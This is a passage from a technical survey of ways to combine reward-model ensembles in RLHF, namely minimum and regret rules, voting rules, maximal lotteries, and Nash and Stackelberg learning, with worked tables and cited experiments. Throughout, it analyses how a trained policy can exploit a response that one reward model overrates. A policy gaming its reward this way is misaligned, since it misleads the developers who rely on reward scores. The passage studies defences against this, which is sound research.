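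| Each member centred | −2 | −1.67 | −3 | −3 | B | B |

None of these shifts changes any member's ranking or the gaps between its scores. When M1's scores are 10 points lower, they are the lowest that A, B and C each receive, so the minimum follows M1's ranking and picks its favourite, A. Once D is available, the rule picks D, the response it was supposed to exclude. M1's inflated score for D is now 8, and D's lowest score is M3's 1, which is higher than the lowest score for A, B or C.

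Shifts this large are realistic. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared reward models built on five different language models and found average scores from about −1 to 6.7. Centring makes the members' scores comparable, but it also requires choosing which scores count as equally good across members. In this example, centring changes the winner from C to B.

The variance penalty has the same weakness. When M1's scores are lowered by 10, A wins the cycle for every λ, and rejecting D takes a λ above 0.2, up from 0.026. Part of the variance then comes from differences between the models' zero points instead of disagreement about quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The models might still have ranked that answer similarly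 against others, so the spread alone doesn't show how much they disagreed.

Even with sensible zero points, a member that scores everything very low decides the whole ranking under the minimum, and any member can block a response by wrongly giving it a low score. Suppose the search finds a good response of a kind missing from M3's training data, and the members score it 9, 9 and 2. Its mean of 6.67 is well above A's, but the minimum puts it level with B and below C. A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 would put it first, ahead of A, B, C and D, while λ = 0.5 would put C first.

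When the lowest score decides, adding members makes it more likely that a good response is rejected. If each member independently has a 5% chance of badly underrating a good response, at least one of five does so 23% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 40% of the time. The benefit is that a bad response gets through only if every member overrates it. This would almost never happen with five independent members that each had a 5% chance of overrating it, but real reward models share many of their errors.

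This trade makes more sense when a prompt has many good responses. Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt usually has several, so missing one does less harm than training towards a bad one. This is plausible for a request to summarise an article, but less convincing for a hard maths problem, where the only correct solution may be so unusual that most of the reward models give it a low score.

If the reward models represent people, taking the lowest score favours whoever is worst off according to the scores. This protects a minority from responses they strongly dislike, but it can also let one person's mild objection outweigh large benefits to everyone else. Someone who gives everything low scores has the most influence.

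### Mixing the worst case with an ordinary reward

Yan and colleagues try to avoid excessive caution by combining two objectives. One uses a nominal reward, the best available single estimate, and the other uses the worst case over a set of reward functions. The policy maximises

w × nominal objective + (1 − w) × worst-case objective,

so w = 1 is ordinary training and w = 0 is fully pessimistic. Their formula defines the worst case at the policy level, but when they explain the method's effects, they describe taking the minimum reward for each response. The guarantee of 4.80 in the example applies only to the first of these.

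The reward functions come from one model with five output heads. Each head learns from a different fifth of the data and outputs an average score and a standard deviation. The nominal reward is the average from the head with the smallest standard deviation. This takes less compute than training five separate models, but the heads share most of their network, so they may make the same mistakes.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of w and tested it on 16 benchmarks. The following averages cover the 15 that report accuracy.

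| Training | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal reward only (w = 1) | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| Mixture (w = 0.6) | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Worst case only (w = 0) | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The starting model averaged 62.8%, so ordinary training barely helped. Pessimism brought a modest gain, with larger effects on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy after 800 steps was 31.5% with the nominal reward alone, 36.4% with w = 0.6 and 35.7% with the worst case alone. Yan and colleagues introduced the mixture because they expected the pure worst case to be too conservative. Training on the pure worst case improved accuracy more slowly at first but had caught up by 800 steps.

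Training on the lowest head gave better results than training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, worse results on three, and the same result on one. In another test, which replaced the rewards with random numbers, performance fell most when the policy trained on one random reward, less when it trained on the minimum of several, and least when the reward was constant.

The random test suggests that the minimum helps partly by weakening the training signal. The lowest of five independent random scores varies about a third less than a single score, so the policy has less noise to fit. A larger KL penalty would also weaken the signal. To find out how much of the benefit comes from pessimism itself, a developer would need to compare the policies at the same distance from the starting policy.

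### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. Inverting the factor e^(r/β) gives any policy an implicit reward, β log(new probability / starting probability), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula.

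DPO can overfit badly. Fisch and colleagues show that if no response appears in more than one comparison, a flexible policy can keep reducing the loss by pushing the probability of every rejected response towards zero. The preferred responses only need to keep some probability, however small, so the policy can put almost all of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy so that its implicit reward matches the scores of an explicit reward model. In the ensemble version, it has to match only one of several reward models, and a further penalty keeps it near the starting policy. They tested this with five reward models trained on different subsets of summary comparisons. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of comparisons, depending on the subset, so the models differed in how much they favoured length. They report that their methods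 performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on data with a misleading link between length and preference.

In the theory behind the ensemble version, the best worst-case policy is the optimal policy for one of the reward models in the set. On the example table, this holds only if the set also includes weighted averages of M1, M2 and M3. With just those three models, the method has to choose one of their optimal policies. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β = 1, it chooses M3's policy, which differs least from the starting policy because M3's scores are closest together. M3's policy produces C about 71% of the time and lowers the average score under M1, whereas keeping the starting policy would not have lowered any model's average score.

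*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum directly to an ensemble of DPO policies. The method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes its preferences less extreme. It then centres each member's implicit rewards on responses from the other subsets and gives each response the lowest of its centred rewards. If A, B and C appear equally often in the data and in the starting policy, this corresponds to the centred row of the earlier table. At β = 1, the combined policy produces B 51% of the time, A 36% and C 13%.

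To sample from this policy, PEPO drafts a response with one member and accepts it more often when the other members also give it a high probability. This is slow when the members disagree. Without the centring, the lowest probability any member gives is 1.6% for A, 3.5% for B and 0.2% for C. These add up to 5.3%, so the sampler would need about 19 drafts per response returned. A faster version takes the minimum one token at a time, but it only approximates the intended policy.

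Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, PEPO comes close to any policy whose responses the data covers well. The key quantity is

C* = average over prompts of the sum over responses of (comparison policy's probability)² / (probability in the data).

The bound on PEPO's shortfall grows with the square root of C* and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO depends on the worst-covered of all policies, including undesirable ones. If C makes up a third of the responses in the data, C* is 3 for a policy that always produces C. For a policy that always produces a response found once in a thousand samples, C* is 1,000, which makes the bound about 18 times weaker. The guarantee is therefore weak for policies that favor rare responses, even good ones.

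The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The proof also requires many ensemble members, such as 22 for a single prompt with five responses at 95% confidence. In practice, two or three members worked best, because each extra member leaves less data for the others.

The experimental results are better than the theory alone would suggest. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With a Llama 8B model, the token-level version of PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best epoch, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic variants of DPO at theirs. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. PEPO takes more compute to run, because it needs every ensemble member each time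 it generates a response. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training, so it suits only the last stage of a training pipeline.

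## Minimax regret

Under the minimum rule, a member that scores everything low decides the whole ranking. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing a member's score for a response with the best score that the same member gives any available response. The difference is that member's regret. The rule picks the response whose largest regret is smallest:

choose y to minimise maxᵢ [ max over z of rᵢ(z) − rᵢ(y) ].

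*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) presents minimax regret as a variant of a rule by Abraham Wald. Wald's rule makes the worst outcome as good as possible, while Savage's makes the worst regret as small as possible. The voting rule called minimax, or Simpson-Kramer, is different from both because it uses only pairwise votes and picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest.

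If only A, B and C are available, M1's best score is 10, M2's is 7 and M3's is 5.

| Response | M1's regret | M2's regret | M3's regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax regret picks B, whereas the mean picked A and the minimum picked C. The resulting order is B, A, C, which keeps the majority preference for B over C and reverses the other two.

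Choosing at random can reduce the largest expected regret further. Savage's simplest example is an offer to bet one unit at even odds. Accepting has a regret of 1 if the bet loses, and refusing has a regret of 1 if it would have won. Deciding by coin toss reduces the expected regret to 1/2 whether the bet wins or loses. For the three responses, the best policy produces A with probability 18/41, B with probability 20/41 and C with probability 3/41. Every member then has an expected regret of 78/41, or about 1.90.

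No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If M1, M2 and M3 have weights of 8/41, 15/41 and 18/41, the weighted regret is 78/41 for every response, so every mixture gives at least one model a regret of 78/41 or more. The previous section used the same weights to prove the policy-level worst case optimal, but the two policies differ a lot. The worst-case policy produces C 85% of the time and gives M1 a regret of 5.20. The regret policy produces C only 7% of the time, but it lowers M3's average from 4.80 to 3.10.

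### Zero points, scales and numbers of members

Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt changes its highest score by the same amount, so its regrets stay the same. Lowering M1's scores by 10, which changed the winner under the minimum rule, therefore has no effect on minimax regret. Minimax regret is equivalent to applying the minimum rule after shifting each member's scores so that its highest-scoring available response gets zero. A member that scores every response low has no extra influence, though it can still prevent a response from winning by scoring it far below its highest-scoring one.

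Savage also argued that evidence can have no effect on a decision made by Wald's rule. Suppose someone has a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one loses 1 point, while using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Only buying guarantees a loss of no more than 1, so Wald's rule selects it however well the old ladder does in tests. Under minimax regret, buying has a regret of 2 if the old ladder is sound, so a good enough test can change the decision.

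Regret still depends on each member's scale. Multiplying M1's scores by more than 4/3 makes A win, and multiplying them by less than 1/2 makes C win. Rescaling each member's scores to run from 0 to 1 produces a three-way tie, because each of A, B and C is some member's last choice and so has a largest regret of 1. Only a mixture can reduce that, and the best one is 33% A, 37% B and 30% C.

The number of members that share a view does not affect the result. Savage describes a version of his rule for groups whose members disagree about the facts, and he calls it "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. If an ensemble contained ten copies of M1, B would still win. Ignoring the number of copies might suit a developer who wants to protect minorities, but it wastes information when the members are noisy estimates of one true score, because ten agreeing estimates should then count for more than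 one.

The rule also takes no account of how plausible each member's scores are. Savage gave the example of an even bet, offered in the 1950s, that combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to choose a side, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the rule reasonable mainly when the smallest achievable regret is low compared with that of other serious options. In his preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

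### How one exploited response corrupts the baseline

Each member's best score depends on which responses the search has found, so a new response can change how the others rank by regret. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken because he learns that the butcher also has geese. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which three options tie for smallest regret, but removing one of them leaves a single winner. Ranking by worst-case value avoids this problem because an option's worst score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

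In the example table, D raises M1's best score from 10 to 18.

| Response | M1's regret | M2's regret | M3's regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The rule now picks D, the response that M1 overrates. M1's regret is measured from its score for D, which no accurately scored response can reach, so A, B and C all have large regrets under M1. M2 and M3 still rank D last, but their regrets for it stay at 5 and 4 however high M1 scores it.

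Minimax regret picks D when M1 scores it above 15, and the mean picks D above 14, so on this table minimax regret offers almost no extra protection. With minimax regret, a best-of-1,000 search returns D and E exactly as often as with the mean, but it returns B instead of A when it finds neither.

Mixing responses doesn't help much. When A, B, C and D are available, the policy with the lowest maximum regret produces D 66% of the time, B 28% and A 6%. When all five responses are available, it produces only the two poor ones, E 54% of the time and D 46%. By contrast, the mixture of the first four chosen by the policy-level worst case never produces D.

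An exploited response can change which response wins even when the rule doesn't pick it. If M1 had scored D at 13 instead of 18, the largest regrets would be 4 for A, 6 for B, 9 for C and 5 for D, and A would win instead of B. Adding a response with scores of 0, 0 and 11 would make C win instead. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. Here the scenarios are the members, and each of A, B and C ranks first for some member. The paper also shows that any rule based on regrets lets other options affect the choice in this way unless it is equivalent to minimising expected cost, which for an ensemble means maximising a weighted average of the scores.

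Adding a response is sometimes harmless. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) lists a weaker form of independence among the axioms for minimax regret, which covers adding options that are never strictly the best. In an ensemble, a response that no member scores above all the others leaves every baseline unchanged. A slightly worse copy of A therefore changes nothing, although it made A win the Borda count. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the axiom also rules out the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly inferior version of it is added. So minimax regret resists near-duplicates and garbled text, but not the high-scoring outliers that a long search tends to find.

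Savage didn't think every such change of mind was absurd. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might reasonably settle on duck after hearing that goose is also available, because some members would then lose more by having chicken. If D were a good response that M1's annotators loved, keeping B would leave them 11 points worse off, and a fair compromise should probably take that into account. We can't tell from the scores alone whether M1's score for D reflects what its annotators would value or is an error.

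### Reward-uncertain decision processes

Researchers worked out how to compute minimax regret for Markov decision processes long before anyone applied it to language models. These processes model an agent that takes actions to move between states and collects rewards along the way. In a reward-uncertain process, the developer knows only that the reward function r lies in some feasible set. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes this set with linear inequalities, such as upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state.

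They represent a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its value is then the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, written r·f. An adversary picks the feasible reward r and the rival policy g that make f look worst, and the developer picks f to keep that gap small:

minimise δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every feasible r.

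This is a linear program with infinitely many constraints, so Regan and Boutilier start with a few, solve the smaller problem, and look for the reward and rival policy that give the solution its largest regret. If that regret is larger than the current δ, they add the corresponding constraint and solve again. Otherwise they have found the optimum.

The method takes three rounds on A, B and C, if it starts with the constraint for M1 alone.

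1. The solution is to produce only A, with δ = 0. M2's regret for A is 4, so M2's constraint joins the program.
2. The solution is A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, with δ = 12/7, or about 1.71. M3's regret is 15/7, or about 2.14, so M3's constraint joins too.
3. The solution is the mixture with δ = 78/41. No member's regret is larger, so the method stops.

Minimax regret is easy to compute for an ensemble with a short list of responses, because it needs just one constraint per member. Adding weighted averages of the members to the feasible set doesn't change the answer, since the regret for an average is never larger than the largest regret among the members.

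In a full decision process, the slowest step is finding the worst reward and rival policy. This requires a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, and the computing time grows faster than the number of states. Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly. Letting the variables take fractional values was far faster and gave an average error well below 10%. Maximising worst-case value takes much less computation, since it requires only two linear programs at each step.

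Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every problem. Their algorithm uses the fact that only nondominated policies matter, meaning those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. These policies divide the set of feasible rewards into regions, one for each policy. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses its borders into neighbouring ones until it has found them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which can be very large, but in experiments it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method that solved ever larger linear programs.

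None of this carries over directly to a language model, because nobody can list all its possible responses. To find M1's true baseline, a developer would have to train a separate policy to maximise M1's score, then do the same for M2 and M3. Training would push each policy towards responses that its reward model scores too highly. Calculating the baseline more accurately would therefore probably make the corruption worse.

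### Regret in language-model training

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid enumerating responses by building the uncertainty around a single reward model. They assume that the true scores for a prompt differ from the model's by at most δ in total, summed over all responses. The adversary's best move is then to put the whole budget on one response. Raising response i by δ raises the best achievable score to rᵢ + δ, but it also raises the policy's own average by δ times πᵢ, the probability that the policy already gives to i. The worst regret is therefore

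δ + maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − the policy's average reward.

To keep the maximum regret small, the policy has to give some probability to every response that might turn out to be the best. Suppose the single reward is the mean of M1, M2 and M3, and δ is 3. The minimax-regret policy then produces A 48% of the time, B 37% and C 15%. Maximising worst-case value over the same set of rewards gives each response a probability of one third, which discards the ranking.

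Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy has at least as high a true value as the worst-case-value policy if the reward model ranks all responses correctly. Adding D breaks that condition because the mean ranks D first. With δ still at 3, the regret policy then produces D 67% of the time, compared with 33% for the worst-case-value policy.

During GRPO training, the method adds a bonus to the reward. The bonus is largest for responses that score high but have low probability under the current policy, and δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its improvement with a separate gold reward model.

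| Method | Highest gold improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed, with growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble mean minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

These results suggest that regret can be a less cautious target than worst-case value, but they offer little evidence about how to combine reward models, because the regret method used only one and so had no cycle to resolve. The simpler version did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the advantage depends on the smoothing and the growing δ. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set δ and tune other settings, which could favour their method if the baselines didn't get the same tuning. A bonus for high-scoring, improbable responses is also a risky way to guard against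 a response like D, which fits that description early in training.

### Protecting the baseline

The most direct fix is to choose each member's baseline before the search begins, or to make it less sensitive to extreme scores. The table below lists several alternatives to the "best available response" baseline and, for each one, the response whose largest shortfall from the baseline is smallest.

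| Baseline for each member | Winner among A, B, C | Winner among A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Best available response | B | D |
| Best of A, B and C, fixed in advance | B | B |
| Average of A, B and C, fixed in advance | B | B |
| Median available response | A and B tie | A |
| Best available response, scores capped at 10 | B | B |

Researchers have trained language models only with baselines like the fixed average. They did so in two pessimistic methods, one by Barla and colleagues and one by Fisch and colleagues, and neither is strictly minimax regret. Barla and colleagues' good results are evidence for their method as a whole, but they don't show how much the baseline contributed.

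An untested extension of the same idea is to measure regret against the best of an early sample, fixed in advance. The drawback is that regret then excludes what a member loses when the search finds something truly better than everything in that sample.

The median comes from *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, which notes that the median reduces the influence of extreme values. D can't win with this baseline, however high M1 scores it, but it still breaks the tie between A and B. Caps are also untested here. On this table, B keeps its win only with a cap between 7 and 11, and D wins with any cap above 15, but a developer wouldn't know those numbers in advance.

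Another option is to limit how far the rival policy can move. Wang and colleagues analyse a version in which both the chosen policy and its rivals must stay close to the starting policy, but they didn't train a model this way. The limit has to be tight. If the starting policy produces D once in a thousand samples, a rival that always produces D has a KL divergence from it of log 1,000, or about 6.9. A limit of 1 lets the rival produce D up to about 22% of the time, and a limit of 0.1 up to about 4%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best regret-trained policy had a KL divergence of about 32. A limit of 32 would let a rival always produce a response that the starting policy writes once in 79 trillion samples.

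A developer could also have people check the responses that set the baselines. Regan and Boutilier used regret to decide which rewards to ask a person about, focusing on the uncertain rewards that most affected the chosen policy or the adversary's. In a server-allocation problem with 900 unknown rewards, regret fell almost to zero after about 200 yes-or-no questions. These questions covered 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for questions chosen using worst-case value.

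Nobody appears to have tried this with an ensemble of language-model reward models, but it would take little work, since each prompt has at most one baseline-setting response per member, barring ties. With all five responses available, D sets the baseline for M1 and E sets it for M2 and M3, so checking those two would expose both poor responses.

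## Rules based on pairwise majorities: breaking the cycle or randomising over it

The mean and minimax regret both pick D over A, B and C because they use the size of M1's score. Another family of rules uses only head-to-head votes, which count how many members prefer one response to another. Except for Borda count, which is included for comparison, the voting rules in this section all pick the Condorcet winner if one exists. They therefore pick E when all five responses are available, but they differ in how they handle a cycle.

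The example table can't separate them, because A, B and C each win one vote by 2 to 1 and lose another by 2 to 1. Suppose instead that the ensemble has eleven members. Five rank the responses A > B > C, four rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B.

| Comparison | Votes | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 4 | 3 |
| B against C | 9 to 2 | 7 |
| C against A | 6 to 5 | 1 |

### Dropping the weakest majority

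The Simpson-Kramer rule picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. A loses only to C, by one vote, while B's worst defeat is by three votes and C's is by seven, so A wins.

Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. Here it keeps B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A, which gives the order A, B, C.

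Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the members' pairwise preferences as possible. The order A, B, C agrees with 7 + 9 + 5 = 21 of the 33 preferences, and the next best, B, C, A, with 19, so A wins again. The Copeland rule, which counts pairwise wins, leaves a tie because each response has one win.

B wins under Borda count, with 13 points to A's 12 and C's 8. Its large win over C gives it enough points to make up for losing to A.

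If the votes are noisy estimates of a true order, dropping the weakest majority makes sense, since it is the one most likely to be wrong. The majority for C over A would reverse if one member switched its vote, while reversing B over C would take four. If the members represent people, dropping the weakest majority still overrules six of the eleven, though overturning either of the others would overrule more.

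Simpson-Kramer, ranked pairs and Kemeny pick the same winner from a three-response cycle if no two majorities are the same size. With more responses, their winners can differ, and Kemeny's rule also becomes slow to compute. A developer can check all 40,320 orders of eight responses, but 16 responses have about 21 trillion orders.

In the example table, D loses to every other response, so Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny never pick it, however high M1 scores it. The near-copies that let D win the Borda count don't help it, because they lose to A, B and C too.

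Simpson-Kramer is less safe. With A, B, C and D available, all four have a worst defeat of 2 to 1, so D ties for first. D can also win outright. Suppose nine members split evenly between the three rankings of A, B and C, and four of them put D first while the other five put it last. D loses to each of the others by 5 to 4, but A, B and C each lose once by 6 to 3, so Simpson-Kramer picks D.

As with Borda count, the protection fails if M2 also ranks D first, because D then beats A, B and C by 2 to 1.

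### Smoothed and learned voting rules

Under these rules, a single changed vote can switch the winner. This is awkward for a developer who wants to build the rule into a training objective, because gradient descent needs an output that changes gradually. A simple fix is to smooth the Copeland rule by giving each response the score

sum over rivals z of σ(k × (p(y, z) − 1/2)),

where p(y, z) is the share of members that prefer y to z, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−t), and k sets how sharply the score reacts near a tied vote. If k is small, σ is nearly a straight line and the scores give the Borda order. If k is very large, each term is close to 0 or 1 and the scores count pairwise wins. With the eleven members, B wins when k is below about 9 and A wins above that. At very large k, all three scores approach 1. The smoothing constant therefore decides the winner, much as the size of the variance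 penalty did.

Another approach is to train a neural network to act as the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews networks that imitate rules such as Kemeny, which are slow to compute exactly. Some of these networks output a probability for each response, which gives a smooth target. A network can predict a rule's usual winner accurately and still violate the principles that define the rule, especially on unfamiliar patterns of votes. Some early networks behaved like Borda count even when trained on other rules.

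A developer can compute ranked pairs exactly in a fraction of a second for a short list of sampled responses, so using an imitation of the rule adds risk for little benefit. An imitation makes more sense when the developer needs gradients through the rule.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule can also keep all three majorities and randomise over the responses. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

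The definition describes a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The player whose response wins the majority vote scores the margin of victory, and the other player loses the same amount. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an average score above zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some mixture of responses guarantees an average of at least zero, and any such mixture is a maximal lottery.

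Suppose a player picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. To avoid losing on average against each fixed response, these must satisfy

- against A: c − 3b ≥ 0
- against B: 3a − 7c ≥ 0
- against C: 7b − a ≥ 0.

The first condition requires c to be at least 3b. The second then requires a to be at least 7b, and the third requires a to be at most 7b. So a = 7b and c = 3b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives A 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11. For the three-member example table, the same rule gives A, B and C one third each and D zero.

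Each response's probability is proportional to the majority between the other two. As a result, the lottery picks B only 9% of the time, even though four of the eleven members rank it first. Moving B down in a member's ranking can also raise B's probability, which can't happen under Borda count. If one of the members that rank the responses A, B, C switched to A, C, B, the vote for B over C would narrow to 8 to 3. The probabilities of A, B and C would then be 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, so B's would rise from 9% to 11%.

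A maximal lottery is much easier to compute than a Kemeny ranking because it is the solution of a linear program with one variable per response. A developer can sample a batch of responses, have every reward model score them, compute the lottery and draw one response. Drawing at random also allows guarantees that no deterministic rule can offer together. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them. Adding exact copies of a response only splits that response's probability among the copies, and if two groups of voters have the same maximal lottery, so does the combined group.

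### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, has the policy play the same game against another policy. One policy's payoff is

its win rate − β × KL(policy, starting policy) + β × KL(opponent, starting policy),

and training looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy could do better by changing on its own. Without the KL terms and with a short list of responses, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery.

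As β shrinks and optimization gets stronger, the policy therefore approaches a mix of responses rather than a single one. With the eleven members, the mix is 64% A, 9% B and 27% C.

In practice, the opponent is usually a version of the policy itself. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several outputs from the current policy, compare every pair, and use each output's win rate as its reward. They prove that one policy playing against itself is enough because the game is the same for both sides.

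The proof covers the average of all the policies produced during training, not the last one, which may still be moving around the cycle, as it could when Borda scores came from the policy's own samples. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(s × margin), where s is the step size and the margin is the response's average lead over the current policy, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With the three-member votes on A, B and C, the three margins always add up to zero, so the multiplications leave the product of the three probabilities unchanged.

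With very small steps, the rescaling hardly matters and the product stays constant. A policy that starts at 60% A, 20% B and 20% C then moves in a loop. A's probability falls to about 13% and climbs back to 60%, and B and C do the same in turn. Averaged over time, each response's probability in this loop is still one third. With larger steps, the sum before rescaling is always slightly above 1, so rescaling reduces the product at every update. The policy then spirals outward and spends longer and longer producing almost only one response at a time.

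A developer can use the average by saving many versions of the policy and picking one at random for each request, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of space. Another option is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting policy and gives the game a single equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues also cite newer methods, such as EGPO, whose last policy is proven to converge.

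Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks, not language models. They created cyclic preferences by combining groups that wanted different things. Self-play consistently found the mixed solution, while training on a fitted reward model always produced a deterministic policy. When a true reward existed, self-play needed fewer samples than the reward-model method, and when they added noise to the comparisons, it did about as well.

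### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues object to Nash learning because its randomness may be unwelcome where users expect consistent answers. They propose a game in which one policy, the leader, writes a response, and a second policy, the follower, sees it and tries to write one that beats it. They call this Stackelberg learning, after the economist who studied games with a first mover.

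Without KL penalties, the follower always plays the response that beats the leader's by the largest margin. The leader can't hide its choice, so it gains nothing by randomising, and its best choice is the response whose worst defeat is smallest, which is the Simpson-Kramer winner. With the eleven members, the leader always produces A, and the follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. The leader's strategy also has the same weakness as Simpson-Kramer, so in the nine-member ensemble above it would produce D.

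The follower is useful when a user can ask for another try. Suppose each of the three rankings belongs to a third of users, and a user keeps asking until the model produces their favourite response. Independent draws from the Nash policy produce it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. Calling the leader once and then the follower repeatedly goes round the cycle, so it produces the favourite within two tries 67% of the time and within three tries every time.

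In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues estimated preferences from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people rated on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of three methods and used a learned preference model to compare the outputs. The table shows each row's score against each column, where 50% is a tie.

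| Policy | Starting model | Ordinary reward training | Nash learning | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The leader and the Nash policy performed almost equally well, so avoiding randomness neither helped nor hurt here. The follower did better, but it needed an extra generation for every answer. Asking a model to improve an answer was not enough to get the same effect. When the model with ordinary reward training revised its own answers, the revisions scored only 40% against the originals. The Stackelberg follower improved the Nash policy's answers as well as its own, scoring 60% against them.

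A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares chat answers and corrects for length, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons, a version of it trained with DPO won 33.4%, the leader won 35.0% and the follower won 44.6%. But the follower was the least accurate of the four on IFEval, which tests how well models obey explicit instructions. It scored 61.9%, against 67.5% for the starting model, 71.7% for the leader and 75.2% for the DPO version.

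### Preference models that can represent a cycle

Nash and Stackelberg learning both need a way to compare two responses without first giving each a score. An ensemble can do this by voting, and a single model can do it if it represents each response with more than one number.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use an existing design called the General Preference Model. In its simplest form, the model places each response on a circle, and the score for one response against another is

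λ × sin(angle of the first − angle of the second),

where λ is a positive weight that depends on the prompt. The score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score gap. If A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with a score of 0.87λ. With λ at 0.8, each score is 0.69, which gives exactly the two-thirds majorities that no single reward function can match. The full model uses several planes with separate weights, each meant to capture a different aspect of quality.

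Their training method is a variant of GRPO. For each plane, it averages a response's scores against the rest of the sampled group and normalises the averages. It then sums the planes using the model's weights. The method also tracks how much each plane contributes to the variation between responses. If one plane starts to dominate, the method lowers that plane's weight and raises the KL penalty.

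Each response still gets one score per group. If the group contains one A, one B and one C in a perfect cycle, all three score zero and training pushes towards none of them. If the group contains unequal numbers of A, B and C, the policy can cycle as it does in plain self-play.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods, pairing each separately with an ordinary reward model and with the General Preference Model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPPO and GPO are iterative self-play methods.

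| Method | Ordinary reward model | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GRPO or its new variant | 41.9% | 56.5% |

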